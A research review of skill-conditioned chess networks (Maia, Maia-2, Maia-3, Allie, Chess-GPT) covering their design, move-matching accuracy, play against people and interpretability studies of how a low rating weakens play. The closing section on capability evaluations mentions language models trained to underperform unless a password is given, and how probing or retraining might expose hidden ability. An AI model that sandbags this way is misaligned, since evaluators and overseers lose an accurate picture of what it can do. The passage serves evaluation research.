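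Ordinary chess engines don't behave like this when weakened. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how many moves ahead Stockfish could look, a common way to make it beatable. These versions matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and all of them matched strong players better than weak ones. Even for fairly weak players, one of the strongest versions predicted moves best. Versions of Leela from early in its training gave a similar result. One matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

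A program can therefore lose as often as a player rated 1100 without making the moves such a player would make. Karvonen's win rates do not rule this out for the weakened Chess-GPT.

### Eleven rating categories in one network

The nine Maia networks were trained separately, so they differ by accident as well as in skill. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a mate-in-one puzzle that the 1100 network solves and the 1700 network gets wrong. The paper replaces the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs.

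Maia-2 sorts ratings into eleven categories: below 1100, nine hundred-point ranges, and 2000 or above. Each category has its own list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, which the network learns in training. A convolutional network first turns the board into eight feature maps, each an 8-by-8 grid that responds to some learned pattern. An attention layer then combines the maps. It compares a query vector q from one map with a key vector k from another, and a higher product q·k means that the second map contributes more. Maia-2 adds a vector s, calculated from the embeddings of the two players, to every query:

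$$(q + s)\cdot k = q\cdot k + s\cdot k$$

The extra term raises or lowers a map's contribution according to the ratings. s depends only on the ratings, but k depends on the board, so the same ratings can have different effects in different positions.

Tang and colleagues used rating categories instead of a single number because players' behavior doesn't change in proportion to their rating. As a result, the model gets the same rating category for players rated 1105 and 1195, and likewise for players rated 2000 and 2800.

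Two versions of the model were trained on the games that Maia had used, one with the attention mechanism and one that simply attached the rating embeddings to the board features. The version with attention matched 52.7% of moves on Maia's test positions, and the simpler version matched 51.8%. Most of the accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the attention mechanism.

The larger improvement is in consistency. Tang and colleagues measured how the probability of the best move changes as the stated rating increases. With Maia-2, it rose at every step in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the nine separate networks. In the mate-in-one puzzle, it rose from 22% at a rating of 1100 to 45% at 1900. The design doesn't force the probability to rise, and the other 73% of positions aren't necessarily errors, since intermediate players may fall for traps that beginners don't notice.

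With Maia-2, researchers can also vary one player's rating while holding the other's fixed. Changing the rating of the player to move changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6%. The earlier Maia networks couldn't be used for this comparison because they were trained only on games between players in the same rating range. For Maia-2, Tang and colleagues included more of the rare games between mismatched players.

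### A straight line between two learned points

Zhang and colleagues treated chess as a language when they built Allie, the model from *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Allie has 355 million parameters and started from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI text model. It reads a game as a sequence of moves, with one token for each of 1,968 possible moves, whereas Chess-GPT reads single characters. It predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win.

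Two tokens at the start of each game state the players' ratings. A separate token for every possible rating would have had few games to learn from, and nothing in such tokens would reflect that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Zhang and colleagues instead had the model learn just two embeddings, a weak one for a rating of 500 and a strong one for 3000, and they mix the two for a player rated k:

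$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

For a player rated 1750, γ is 1250/2500 = 0.5, and the token is the midpoint of the two embeddings. For a player rated 2500, γ is 0.2, so the token is four fifths of the way to the strong end. Zhang and colleagues call these mixtures soft tokens. Rearranging the formula gives

$$e_k = e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k-500}{2500}\,(e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}})$$

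which has the same form as adding a skill vector, x + αp. The direction is the strong embedding minus the weak one, and every 100 rating points move the token 4% of the way along it.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method in Maia-3 but places the ends of the line at 0 and 5000, so γ = (5000 − k)/5000. A rating of 1750 now gives γ = 0.65. The new endpoints don't change what the model can represent, because both formulas space the ratings evenly along a line and training can put that line anywhere. Monroe and colleagues note that feeding in the rating as a plain number would have been equally expressive.

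Maia-3 is otherwise quite different from Allie. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each token lists which piece stands on the square now and which stood there in each of the last seven positions, followed by the embeddings of both ratings. Allie instead receives the ratings at the start of the sequence and has to carry them forward. Maia-3 also adjusts the attention between squares to the position, because two squares on a diagonal affect each other more when the diagonal is open than when it is blocked. It scores each move as a pair of squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches. CSSLab, the University of Toronto lab behind the Maia models, now recommends on its *Maia-2* code page that new projects use Maia-3.

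In Allie and Maia-3, then, skill enters along a single straight line because their designers put it there. Karvonen had to find Chess-GPT's skill direction by comparing games with known ratings, and nobody knows how many rating points a given α is worth. In Allie, moving the token 8% of the way from weak to strong means a rating 200 points higher, by definition. The existence of the line in these models is no evidence that a network would arrange skill this way on its own. (Maia-2 has eleven learned points that need not lie on any line, and the original Maia has no embedding for skill at all.)

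A linear rating input also doesn't force the model's play to change in proportion to the rating, which is what concerned Tang and colleagues. The later layers are nonlinear and can turn equal steps in the input into unequal changes in play.

### How often the models pick the human's move

All four designs have results on the 884,049 blitz positions that Zhang and colleagues used to test GPT-3.5 with a fixed header. The parameter counts are those Monroe and colleagues list. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 0.1 points.

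| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, network nearest in rating | 92 million in nine networks | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

Differences in training data make this an imperfect comparison of designs. Maia-2 was trained only on rapid games, which give players more time than blitz. Tang and colleagues point out that a rapid rating of 1800 on Lichess indicates a considerably weaker player than a blitz rating of 1800. The ratings Maia-2 receives for blitz games therefore indicate stronger players than the same ratings did in training. Many of the test positions also come from players rated above 2000, and neither Maia nor Maia-2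 distinguishes between ratings in that range. Maia-2 beat the best single Maia network by 1.9 points on Maia's own test positions, with players grouped into three skill levels and each level counted equally.

Allie was trained on blitz games from 2022, the same kind and year as the test games, and Maia-3 on blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025. When Zhang and colleagues halved Allie's training data, its accuracy fell by 1.0 points, while doubling the model's size raised accuracy by only 0.3. Some of Maia-3's lead over Allie may therefore come from training on games from a longer period. That less easily explains why the small version of Maia-3 comes within 0.3 points of a model 70 times its size.

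None of these models could predict every move, because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. If players of a certain rating choose one move 40% of the time in some position, another 35% and a third 25%, even the best possible model would match only 40% of their moves there. Nobody knows the average of this limit over real positions. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weak and intermediate players is already close to its limit, at around 50%, because those players are inconsistent. Maia-3 made its largest gains on very strong players, up to 5 percentage points over the best earlier model without search.

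### What move-matching leaves out

The measure is based on how often a model agrees with people on individual moves, which is much closer to human likeness than a win rate. But only the model's top move affects the score. If people play three moves in a position 40%, 35% and 25% of the time, a model that gives the most popular move a 99% probability scores just as well as one that gets all three frequencies right, although it would play far more predictably than people do.

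Perplexity takes into account the probabilities a model assigns to moves. It is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a perplexity of 4 is equivalent to assigning equal probability to four moves, one of which was played. On a set of positions with Stockfish evaluations, Maia-2 reached 4.07 and the 1900 network of Maia 4.67. Accuracy and perplexity can rank models differently. For players rated below 1600, the 1100 network had higher accuracy than the 1900 network (51.5% against 48.5%) but worse perplexity (5.05 against 4.44), though these figures come from different test positions.

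Move-matching accuracy also changes little with playing strength. The networks that imitate players rated 1100 and 1900 predict the same move in 65% of positions. For players rated 1100, the 1900 network matches 46% of moves, at most about five percentage points fewer than the 1100 network. Players at many levels would choose most of the moves in a game, and a few other moves decide the result.

Suppose in one position out of twenty, two moves look equally natural but one of them loses a piece. A player rated 2500 avoids the losing move 98% of the time. A model that can't tell the moves apart gives each 50%. Its accuracy falls by 48 points in those positions, but only 2.4 points overall. If it plays 40 moves by sampling from its probabilities, though, it will lose about one piece per game, while the strong player loses one every 25 games.

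Move-matching tests also take every position from a game between people. When a model plays a whole game, its own earlier moves can lead to positions that people seldom reach.

### Whether stating a rating produces the strength

Zhang and colleagues tested playing strength by letting people play against their models on Lichess. Over several weeks, they collected 7,483 blitz games between 2,412 players and five systems: four versions of Allie and the set of Maia networks. The search-free version of Allie received its opponent's rating as its own and sampled its moves at temperature 1. If stating a rating were enough to make the model play at that strength, it would score 50% against players of every rating.

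Zhang and colleagues divided the human players into 200-point rating groups and, for each group, measured the gap between the system's performance rating and the players' average rating.

| System | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
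| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Search-free Allie was roughly an even match for players rated below about 2100. It fell about 360 points short against those rated 2500, and it scored only 11.1% against players above 2400. The shortfall is much too large to be chance. If the games were split evenly among the five systems and eight rating groups, each system would have played just under 200 games per group, and luck alone would give even a perfectly matched system an average gap of about 20 points.

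A stated rating is therefore enough for intermediate players but not for the strongest. The result for Maia makes this especially clear, because its highest network learned only from players rated 1900 to 1999 and did as well against 2500 players as Allie did with an input of 2500. Maia's practice of always playing the most likely move may have helped, but the same practice added only 124 points to Allie's performance at this level (see the previous section), a third of the shortfall.

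Monte Carlo tree search made up the rest. It tries out possible continuations and favors those with better predicted outcomes, while staying close to the moves that the model predicts a person would play. The fixed version tries 50 continuations at every move. The adaptive version also averages 50, but varies the number in proportion to the time that Allie predicts a person would spend on the position. Concentrating the search on difficult positions added 210 points against players rated 2500.

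Both searches use only what Allie learned from human games, without a chess engine's evaluations. Their success suggests that the search-free model was limited by a lack of calculation rather than by its rating input. The same limit probably explains why adding the skill vector helped Chess-GPT so little in ordinary games.

The adaptive search also shows how little move-matching reveals about strength. It raised Allie's performance against the best players by almost 400 points and its overall accuracy by 0.2, although the gain in accuracy was larger for players above 2300. In a survey after the games, many players praised Allie as humanlike but complained of blunders late in the game. In the move-matching test, the late game is where Allie's predictions are most accurate. (The players knew that they were facing a program, which may have colored their answers.)

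Monroe and colleagues test Maia-3's predictions but not its play against people. Its large gains in predicting strong players' moves might close part of the gap at 2500 without search, and repeating the Lichess study with Maia-3 would show how much.

### Why earlier moves still help

In chess, the current position and a few extra facts, such as which castling moves are still available, determine what can happen next. A model that knows the position and the players' ratings might therefore seem not to need the earlier moves. Tang and colleagues left them out of Maia-2 on the grounds that, anecdotally, they have little effect on human decisions.

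Measurements disagree. Monroe and colleagues trained the small version of Maia-3 with different amounts of history, always stating both ratings:

| Earlier positions in the input | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% |
| 7 | 55.4% |
| 31 | 55.4% |

The gain of 1.4 points from history was largest for weak players and shrank steadily as ratings rose. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that the previous twelve half-moves added about 3 points in Maia, whose networks are also each trained on one rating range. (Monroe and colleagues list Maia as a model without history, which doesn't fit the original description.) These gains are about as large as Maia-2's lead over Maia on Maia's own test positions. But even without history and with fewer parameters, Maia-3's move-matching accuracy was 2 points higher than Maia-2's, so history explains only part of the difference between them.

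There are several ways in which earlier moves could help when the model already knows the rating:

- **Plans.** Someone who has just moved a knight towards the enemy king probably intends to continue the attack. The last move also shows what the player is reacting to, such as a capture that calls for a recapture.
- **Individual style.** Two players rated 1500 may differ consistently, one trading pieces whenever possible and the other avoiding trades.
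- **Form on the day.** A rating summarizes many past games. The person may be tired today, or may have improved faster than the rating shows.
- **The rules.** Maia-3's input has no marker for castling rights or for en passant, a pawn capture that is legal only right after the opponent's pawn has advanced two squares. Recent positions can supply some of this information, but it matters in too few positions to be a likely explanation for most of the gain.

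Style and form are closely related to the skill estimate that Chess-GPT would need. In the mixture formula, a stated rating would make that estimate unnecessary only if all players with that rating played alike. They don't, so a model can start from the rating and still learn from the moves how this particular person is playing. Monroe and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind, suggesting that history provides information about the player and helps most with weak players because their moves are the least predictable.

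The lack of any further gain from 31 positions counts somewhat against the idea that earlier positions help by revealing something about the player. Seven earlier positions include only three moves by the player whose turn it is, while 31 include fifteen. Regan and Haworth's figures showed that three moves give very little evidence of skill, so the other twelve should add to what the network can learn about the player. A plan or a reaction to the last move, by contrast, would be visible almost at once. But knowing more about a player only occasionally changes the most likely move, so the benefit might be too small to show up in this measure. A network with 5 million parameters may also be unable to infer the quality of old moves from a stack of board positions.

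The larger gain for weak players is also ambiguous. Their form may vary more from game to game, but they may also react more to the piece that just moved. The published data can't separate the effect of plans from that of style or form.

A test could separate these two explanations by giving the model seven positions from earlier in the same game and withholding the latest ones. Those positions would still contain evidence about the player but much less about the current plan. If most of the 1.4 points remained, the model would be learning about the player, whereas if they disappeared, it would mainly be following the plan.

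## What changes inside a model when its rating input changes

Researchers can change the rating given to a rating-conditioned model while keeping the position and the network's weights fixed. Any difference in the activations or the chosen move must then come from the rating. Chess-GPT doesn't allow such a clean comparison because its only evidence of skill is the moves, and different moves usually lead to a different position.

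Two studies from 2026 investigated how a low rating makes a model play worse. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues compared Maia-2's activations at different ratings, and David Litman removed small parts of Maia-3 to see which ones matter at each rating.

### Blunders that disappear at higher ratings

A model that blunders at a low rating may lack the information to avoid the blunder, or it may have the information but use it less. *Playing Dumb* tries to distinguish between these explanations.

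Jiao, Eilender and colleagues ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all eleven rating categories, always giving both players the same category. They kept the positions where Maia-2's top move was wrong at low ratings, changed to Stockfish's best move at some higher rating, and didn't change back. The move at the lowest rating also had to be a blunder, meaning that it lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. About 1.15 million positions met these conditions.

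To measure what Maia-2 represents about a position, the researchers then defined 172 concepts, each of which a program can mark as present or absent from the current board. Of these, 128 track threatened pieces, with one concept for each side on each of the 64 squares. The concept is present if that side has a piece on the square with more attackers than defenders. The rest cover king and queen safety, forks, pins, and structural features such as a pair of bishops. In 93.6% of the positions, the low-rated move fails to deal with at least one concept that the high-rated move deals with. For example, it might leave a threatened knight where it stands.

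Jiao and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each concept, at each rating and after each of Maia-2's two transformer blocks, for a total of 3,784 probes. Half of the positions for each probe contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy hardly depended on the rating, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points across the eleven ratings for a typical concept.

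Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others, with accuracy only about 0.4 points lower on average. The largest drop came from applying probes trained at the highest rating to activations at the lowest, where they were still right about 93% of the time. The rating therefore changes the activations slightly, but information about these concepts stays in nearly the same form.

### Why the flat result is less surprising than it looks

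Maia-2's design makes it hard for a low rating to remove information about the board. Ratings enter only through the attention queries, so the eight feature maps that go into the first transformer block are the same at every rating.

The blocks add their updates to this input rather than replacing it. The probes read the average over the eight maps, which at rating r we can write as

$$z_r = t + u_r$$

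where t is the average of the inputs and u_r is the average of everything that the blocks have added. Only u_r depends on the rating. A probe with weights w computes w·t + w·u_r, so if t already shows that a knight is under attack, a low rating can hide this only if the updates happen to cancel it. Training gives the model little reason to do that.

Running the same probes on the input to the first block would show how much of the result is due to the design. If the probes are already about 96% accurate there, flat accuracy across ratings was close to inevitable. Maia-3 would be a better test because it receives the ratings along with the pieces, so the ratings can affect every layer.

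Studies of other networks suggest that the result may not generalize. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* found that, in networks trained to emulate human play at different skill levels, many concepts became easier to decode as the level rose. Separate training could explain this difference, since representing a threat that weak players ignore would do little to help a network trained only on their games predict their moves. Maia-2, by contrast, uses the same board encoder for every rating.

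Depth may matter too. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, the early layers of a 270-million-parameter chess transformer encode concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy drops to 50% to 65% in deeper layers. Maia-2 has only two blocks in which information could be lost.

The probes show that when Maia-2 blunders at a low rating, its activations just before it chooses a move usually still contain information about the relevant threat.

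### Retraining only the output layer

Whether that information is enough to find the better move is a separate question. To answer it, Jiao and colleagues retrained Maia-2's output layer and left everything before it unchanged. This layer holds 8.2% of the model's parameters and gives each possible move m a score

$$s_m = w_m \cdot z + b_m$$

where z contains the 1,024 numbers that the rest of the network produces for the position, w_m is the move's own set of weights, and b_m is a constant. Since z stays the same, so does any information that a probe could read from it.

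The researchers trained a separate output layer for each concept, using only positions where the concept is present, the best move deals with it, and the move Maia-2 picks at its lowest rating doesn't. Of the 172 concepts, 71 had the required 500 positions. The training target at all eleven ratings was the best move, which Maia-2 itself picks at its highest rating.

The table shows how often the top move was the best move in positions held back from training. It also includes results from a second experiment, in which the researchers amplified some of Maia-2's internal features.

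| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unmodified | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining shrinks the difference between the lowest and highest rows from 75 points to 8. At ratings where the unmodified model gets the position wrong, it also reduces the average centipawn loss from 225 to 62 and the share of moves that fail to deal with the concept from 93.7% to 4.1%.

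To check whether the layer had learned the right answers for low-rated activations by training on them, Jiao and colleagues repeated the training with activations from the highest rating only. These layers still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band.

### How much the selection of positions explains

The researchers selected only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong in the bottom rating category, so the starting figure of 14.4% doesn't measure how well it usually plays at low ratings. The lowest row combines that category with the 1100–1199 category, where Maia-2 must therefore be right about 29% of the time. The selection also guarantees a large gap for the retraining to close.

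The experiment also leaves out positions where Maia-2 blunders at every rating. The model may well lack the necessary information in those positions, and the experiment doesn't measure how common they are.

A bigger problem is that the same selection makes the right move easier to guess. One concept, for example, is that the opponent has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. In the positions used for this concept, the best move always deals with that piece, typically by capturing it. An output layer could do well by learning a general preference for captures on e5, without learning to distinguish good captures from bad ones. In real games, capturing on e5 is sometimes a mistake, for instance because the piece is bait.

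Such a habit would carry over easily from high-rated to low-rated activations, so the 80.0% result doesn't rule it out. It would also explain why the retrained layers do badly on each other's concepts. From the second rating band upwards, a layer trained on one concept did worse on the others, on average, than the unmodified layer. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that each layer has learned to use knowledge about a specific concept rather than to play better in general. But a layer with a strong preference for captures on e5 would also do badly in positions where the important square is c3.

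One further test is to retrain only the constants b_m, which can make a move more or less likely overall but can't add any new response to the position. If this brought the lowest band close to 80%, most of the improvement would come from a general preference for certain moves. A second test is to try the retrained layers in positions where the concept is present but the best move doesn't use it. A layer that had learned to use the information well should not favor capturing the bait on e5.

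Even a simple preference depends on information from z. If several pieces can capture on e5, for example, the layer needs that information to pick the right one. The experiment therefore probably shows that low-rated activations contain a good part of the information needed to choose the better move, but 82.8% is a generous estimate of how much.

### Amplifying features inside Maia-2

The other experiment changes the activations and leaves the output layer alone. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent a list of activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Jiao and colleagues trained one on the output that the second transformer block's feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. It converts 1,024 numbers into values for 16,384 features and can convert them back.

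For each concept, they ranked the features by how well their activity distinguishes positions with the concept from positions without it. During play, they multiplied up to 20 of the top-ranked features by a factor between 2 and 20, converted the result back into activations, and let Maia-2 finish its calculation. They used training positions to choose the number of features and the factor separately for each concept and rating.

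In the lowest band this raised best-move accuracy from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features. The probes' accuracy changed by only 0.86 points on average, so the amplification doesn't seem to work by making the concepts easier to detect.

The random features are a weak control because most features are inactive in any given position, and multiplying an inactive feature by 20 leaves it at zero. Amplifying the random features did lower the share of moves that failed to deal with the concept, from 93.7% to 83.8%, but a random set disturbs the model less than a set chosen for being active when the concept is present. A fairer control, like the placebo direction in the pin study, would amplify features that are active in the same position but belong to an unrelated concept.

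The selection of test positions helps raise accuracy here as well. If amplifying the features for a threatened knight makes moves that save the knight more likely, accuracy must rise, because dealing with the threat is correct in every test position. The result still adds to the retraining experiment, because strengthening an existing signal improved many of Maia-2's moves without teaching the output layer new answers.

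None of this shows how Maia-2 normally lowers its level of play. The output layer is the same at every rating and doesn't receive the rating directly, so the change has to begin in the attention layers. Jiao and colleagues say that a successful repair at one place doesn't show that the original mechanism is there.

Their concepts are also static. They include facts a program can read from the current board, such as a knight being under attack, but not facts that require looking ahead, such as a rook sacrifice leading to mate three moves later. A low rating might leave the static information unchanged and still reduce what Maia-2 computes about future moves. The researchers leave multi-move planning to future work.

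### Removing attention heads from Maia-3

Litman looked at where in the network the rating takes effect. He used the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between squares. Each head adds its result to the residual stream, so one can remove a head by subtracting its contribution and then see how the score of a particular move changes.

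He did this for all 128 heads at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and summarized the results with what he calls the causal center of mass. If Δ is the change in a move's score after removing head h of layer l, then

$$M_l = \sum_h |\Delta_{l,h}|, \qquad C = \frac{\sum_{l=0}^{7} l\, M_l}{\sum_{l=0}^{7} M_l}$$

C is the average layer number, from 0 to 7, weighted by how much each layer's heads matter for the move. The scores here are the network's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities.

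Most of the study concerns forks, here meaning moves that attack the enemy king and queen at once. The king has to get out of check, so the queen is usually lost. Litman collected 2,000 forks from Lichess games, 500 each by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks. For the main result, he used only the positions where the fork is Maia-3's top move at every rating, 238 to 368 per piece.

Raising the rating input from 700 to 2500 moved the center of mass to deeper layers at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. The margins of error in the table are between 0.03 and 0.05 layers.

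| Piece | Fork | Best other move | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | +0.52 | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| Bishop | +0.55 | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Knight | +0.88 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| Rook | +0.52 | +0.26 | +0.22 |

Litman hadn't expected this result. In an earlier post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 1*, he predicted that tactics would appear in earlier layers as the rating rises, so it's less likely that he chose his methods to get this result.

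Maia-3's rating input moves along a straight line in equal steps, but the center of mass shifts unevenly. Depending on the piece, 41% to 62% of the total shift happens between ratings of 700 and 1000, and the center of mass hardly moves near 2500.

### Whether the shift is about tactics

Good moves become more likely as the rating rises, so the shift could just reflect the fork's rising probability. To check this, Litman measured two moves that become less likely in the same positions, the best move other than the fork and the most likely move that lets the opponent capture a piece for free. Both shifted deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Quiet moves, which capture nothing and create no new threat, also shifted deeper.

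Part of the shift therefore applies to moves in general. In the same positions, a blunder shifts about a third as much as a knight fork and about 40% as much as a pawn fork. The rest of the shift depends more on the type of move than on how hard it is to find. After Litman subtracted the shift of the best other move in a set of Lichess puzzles, the winning move in a mate-in-three shifted no further than the one in a mate-in-one. Sacrifices showed no extra shift that he could distinguish from zero.

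This makes it difficult to interpret the result as deeper calculation of future moves. Litman compares the shift in Maia-3 to the way people plan further ahead as they improve at a game, but a model's layers don't correspond to moves. If deeper layers calculated further ahead, we would expect a larger shift for a mate in three than for a mate in one.

He also edited the positions by moving the enemy king or the target of the attack. For knights, the complete fork shifted by 0.86 layers, more than a check alone (0.40) and an attack on the queen alone (0.34) combined. This doesn't generally hold for the other pieces. With rooks, the shifts for the two parts add up to more than the shift for the fork, and a pawn fork shifts no further than a pawn check alone.

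The controls do not rule out another explanation. At a high rating, Maia-3 has to separate good moves from bad ones more sharply, and the last layers may do this by raising the scores of good moves and lowering those of bad ones. Because the center of mass uses absolute values, a deep head that lowers a blunder's score counts as much as one that raises a fork's score. The center of mass for blunders would then move to deeper layers while blunders became less likely, which is what Litman found.

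His second measure doesn't settle this. It converts the residual stream at each depth into move scores, as if the network ended there, and records when the fork reaches 75% of its final score. The fork reaches that level later at higher ratings, which would happen if the deeper layers contributed more, but also if the last layers merely stretched all the scores. Measuring the difference between the fork's score and another good move's score would remove any stretching that affects both equally.

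### What the deeper heads do

One head in layer 2 raises the score of forks by a roughly constant 0.5 to 0.75 at every rating and for every piece. Two others, in layers 5 and 7, become four to eight times as important for knight forks as the rating rises. At 2500, they account for 30% of the total effect of all heads.

In an invented example, a head in layer 2 contributes 0.6 at every rating, while heads in layers 5 and 7 each contribute 0.1 at a rating of 700 and 0.6 at 2500. The later heads' larger contributions move the center of mass from layer 3.0 to layer 4.7, although the layer 2 head contributes the same amount at both ratings.

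Litman suggests that the shallow head computes something basic, such as where the valuable pieces are, and that the model brings in deeper heads for more specialized work at higher ratings. The head in layer 5 fits this description, because its attention links a valuable piece's square to squares from which a knight could fork that piece and another.

Litman's earlier work shows the risk of trusting such descriptions too quickly. In the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, he found a head that appeared to detect forks. Removing it lowered the score of knight forks by an average of 2.78, while removing any other head in its layer changed the score by no more than 0.14. Further tests in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* showed that removing the head had almost no effect on pawn forks and raised the scores of bad, quiet knight moves by 0.78. Litman now describes it as a head that grades knight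 moves and mostly suppresses pointless ones.

That head also shows that deep layers in Maia-3 suppress bad moves, at least in the smallest version and at the high rating he used. It would be useful to know whether the heads that become more important at high ratings mainly promote good moves or suppress bad ones.

The effect of removing a head only approximates what the head normally contributes, because the later layers then receive a residual stream unlike those they received in training. They may compensate for the missing part or be disrupted by its absence. The center of mass also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which contain a large share of a transformer's parameters.

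The study is a preprint by one author, and its detailed results come from a single model. Litman writes that initial results for the 5-million- and 79-million-parameter versions are consistent with these. His code is public, so others can check this.

### How the two results fit together

Both studies are roughly consistent with a network that builds a description of the board that depends little on the rating, then uses that description differently in later computation depending on the rating. In Maia-2, threats remain readable at every rating but strongly influence the move only when the rating is high. In Maia-3, an early head contributes the same amount at every rating, while deeper heads contribute more at higher ratings.

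Maia-3 is more informative than Maia-2 about the first part of this account because its early layers could use the rating, while Maia-2's board encoder could not. Even so, the effect of one early head in Maia-3 stays constant when the rating changes. However, this result covers only one head's effect on one type of move, and nobody has published concept probes for Maia-3 at different ratings.

The studies' findings may also conflict on whether a low rating leaves the model with less information. Jiao and colleagues probed for forks already on the board. Litman studied forks that the next move would create, which Maia-3 has to compute from the positions of at least three pieces. If its deeper heads do part of this computation only at high ratings, a model given a low rating has less information about the forks available to it.

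A probe could test this by detecting at each layer whether the player to move has a fork available. If its accuracy in Maia-3's deeper layers fell when the rating input was low, weak play would involve missing information as well as unused information. If its accuracy stayed the same, Jiao and colleagues' explanation would also apply to a tactic one move away.

### What this means for Chess-GPT

Chess-GPT's skill signal is strongest at the last layer. Karvonen took this as a hint that the model uses its skill estimate late, when it selects a move. Maia-3's deeper heads also respond most to the rating, which makes this interpretation more plausible.

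The resemblance is only partial. Maia-3 receives the rating at the start and could use it at any layer, so a late effect is some evidence of how the model uses it. Chess-GPT must first infer skill from the moves, so a late signal there might only mean that the estimate takes several layers to compute.

The Maia-2 result is more relevant to the games with random openings, where adding the skill vector restored about half of Chess-GPT's lost win rate. Both results suggest that a model can play weakly while still having much of what stronger play requires. The Maia-2 evidence is cleaner in one respect, because changing the rating input keeps it within the range used in training, whereas adding a skill vector may push the activations well outside their usual range.

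The comparison also suggests a way to investigate the 490-point drop after Karvonen subtracted the vector. If subtracting it works like a low rating in Maia-2, a board probe should remain about as accurate as before while the moves get worse. A large fall in the probe's accuracy would instead suggest that the subtraction damaged the model.

### Weak output and capability evaluations

Developers and regulators often judge what an AI system can do from its answers on a test. Jiao and colleagues argue from their result that this approach can underestimate a model, because one that performs poorly under one condition may already have the knowledge to do better. They recommend testing a model under varied conditions and checking whether a limited intervention, such as retraining only the last layer, improves its performance.

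An evaluator could see Maia-2's stronger moves by setting its rating input to 2000, without retraining it. This is harder when nobody knows which input to change. Jiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained language models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator trying different prompts could easily miss the password, but changing the activations or the last layer might still reveal the hidden ability.

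Such interventions can mislead in the opposite direction. If retraining teaches the model a new habit that happens to suit the test, an evaluator may credit the model with an ability it didn't have before. The possible preference for captures on e5 is an example. The evaluation needs test cases where the habit gives the wrong answer.

This result also matters for programs that simulate students. A simulated beginner that makes a beginner's mistakes may still represent everything an expert would. It can therefore be a poor guide to what a real student doesn't know, even if its answers look realistic.

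In general language models, system instructions, role descriptions and users' prompts would take the place of the rating input. The experiment is harder to run on these models because a model asked to answer like a novice may not imitate one accurately, and there is no equivalent of a chess rating to check it against. Jiao and colleagues caution that they have shown recoverable knowledge only in Maia-2. Their experiments don't establish that language models work the same way, or that a model that gives a weak answer is deliberately concealing what it knows.
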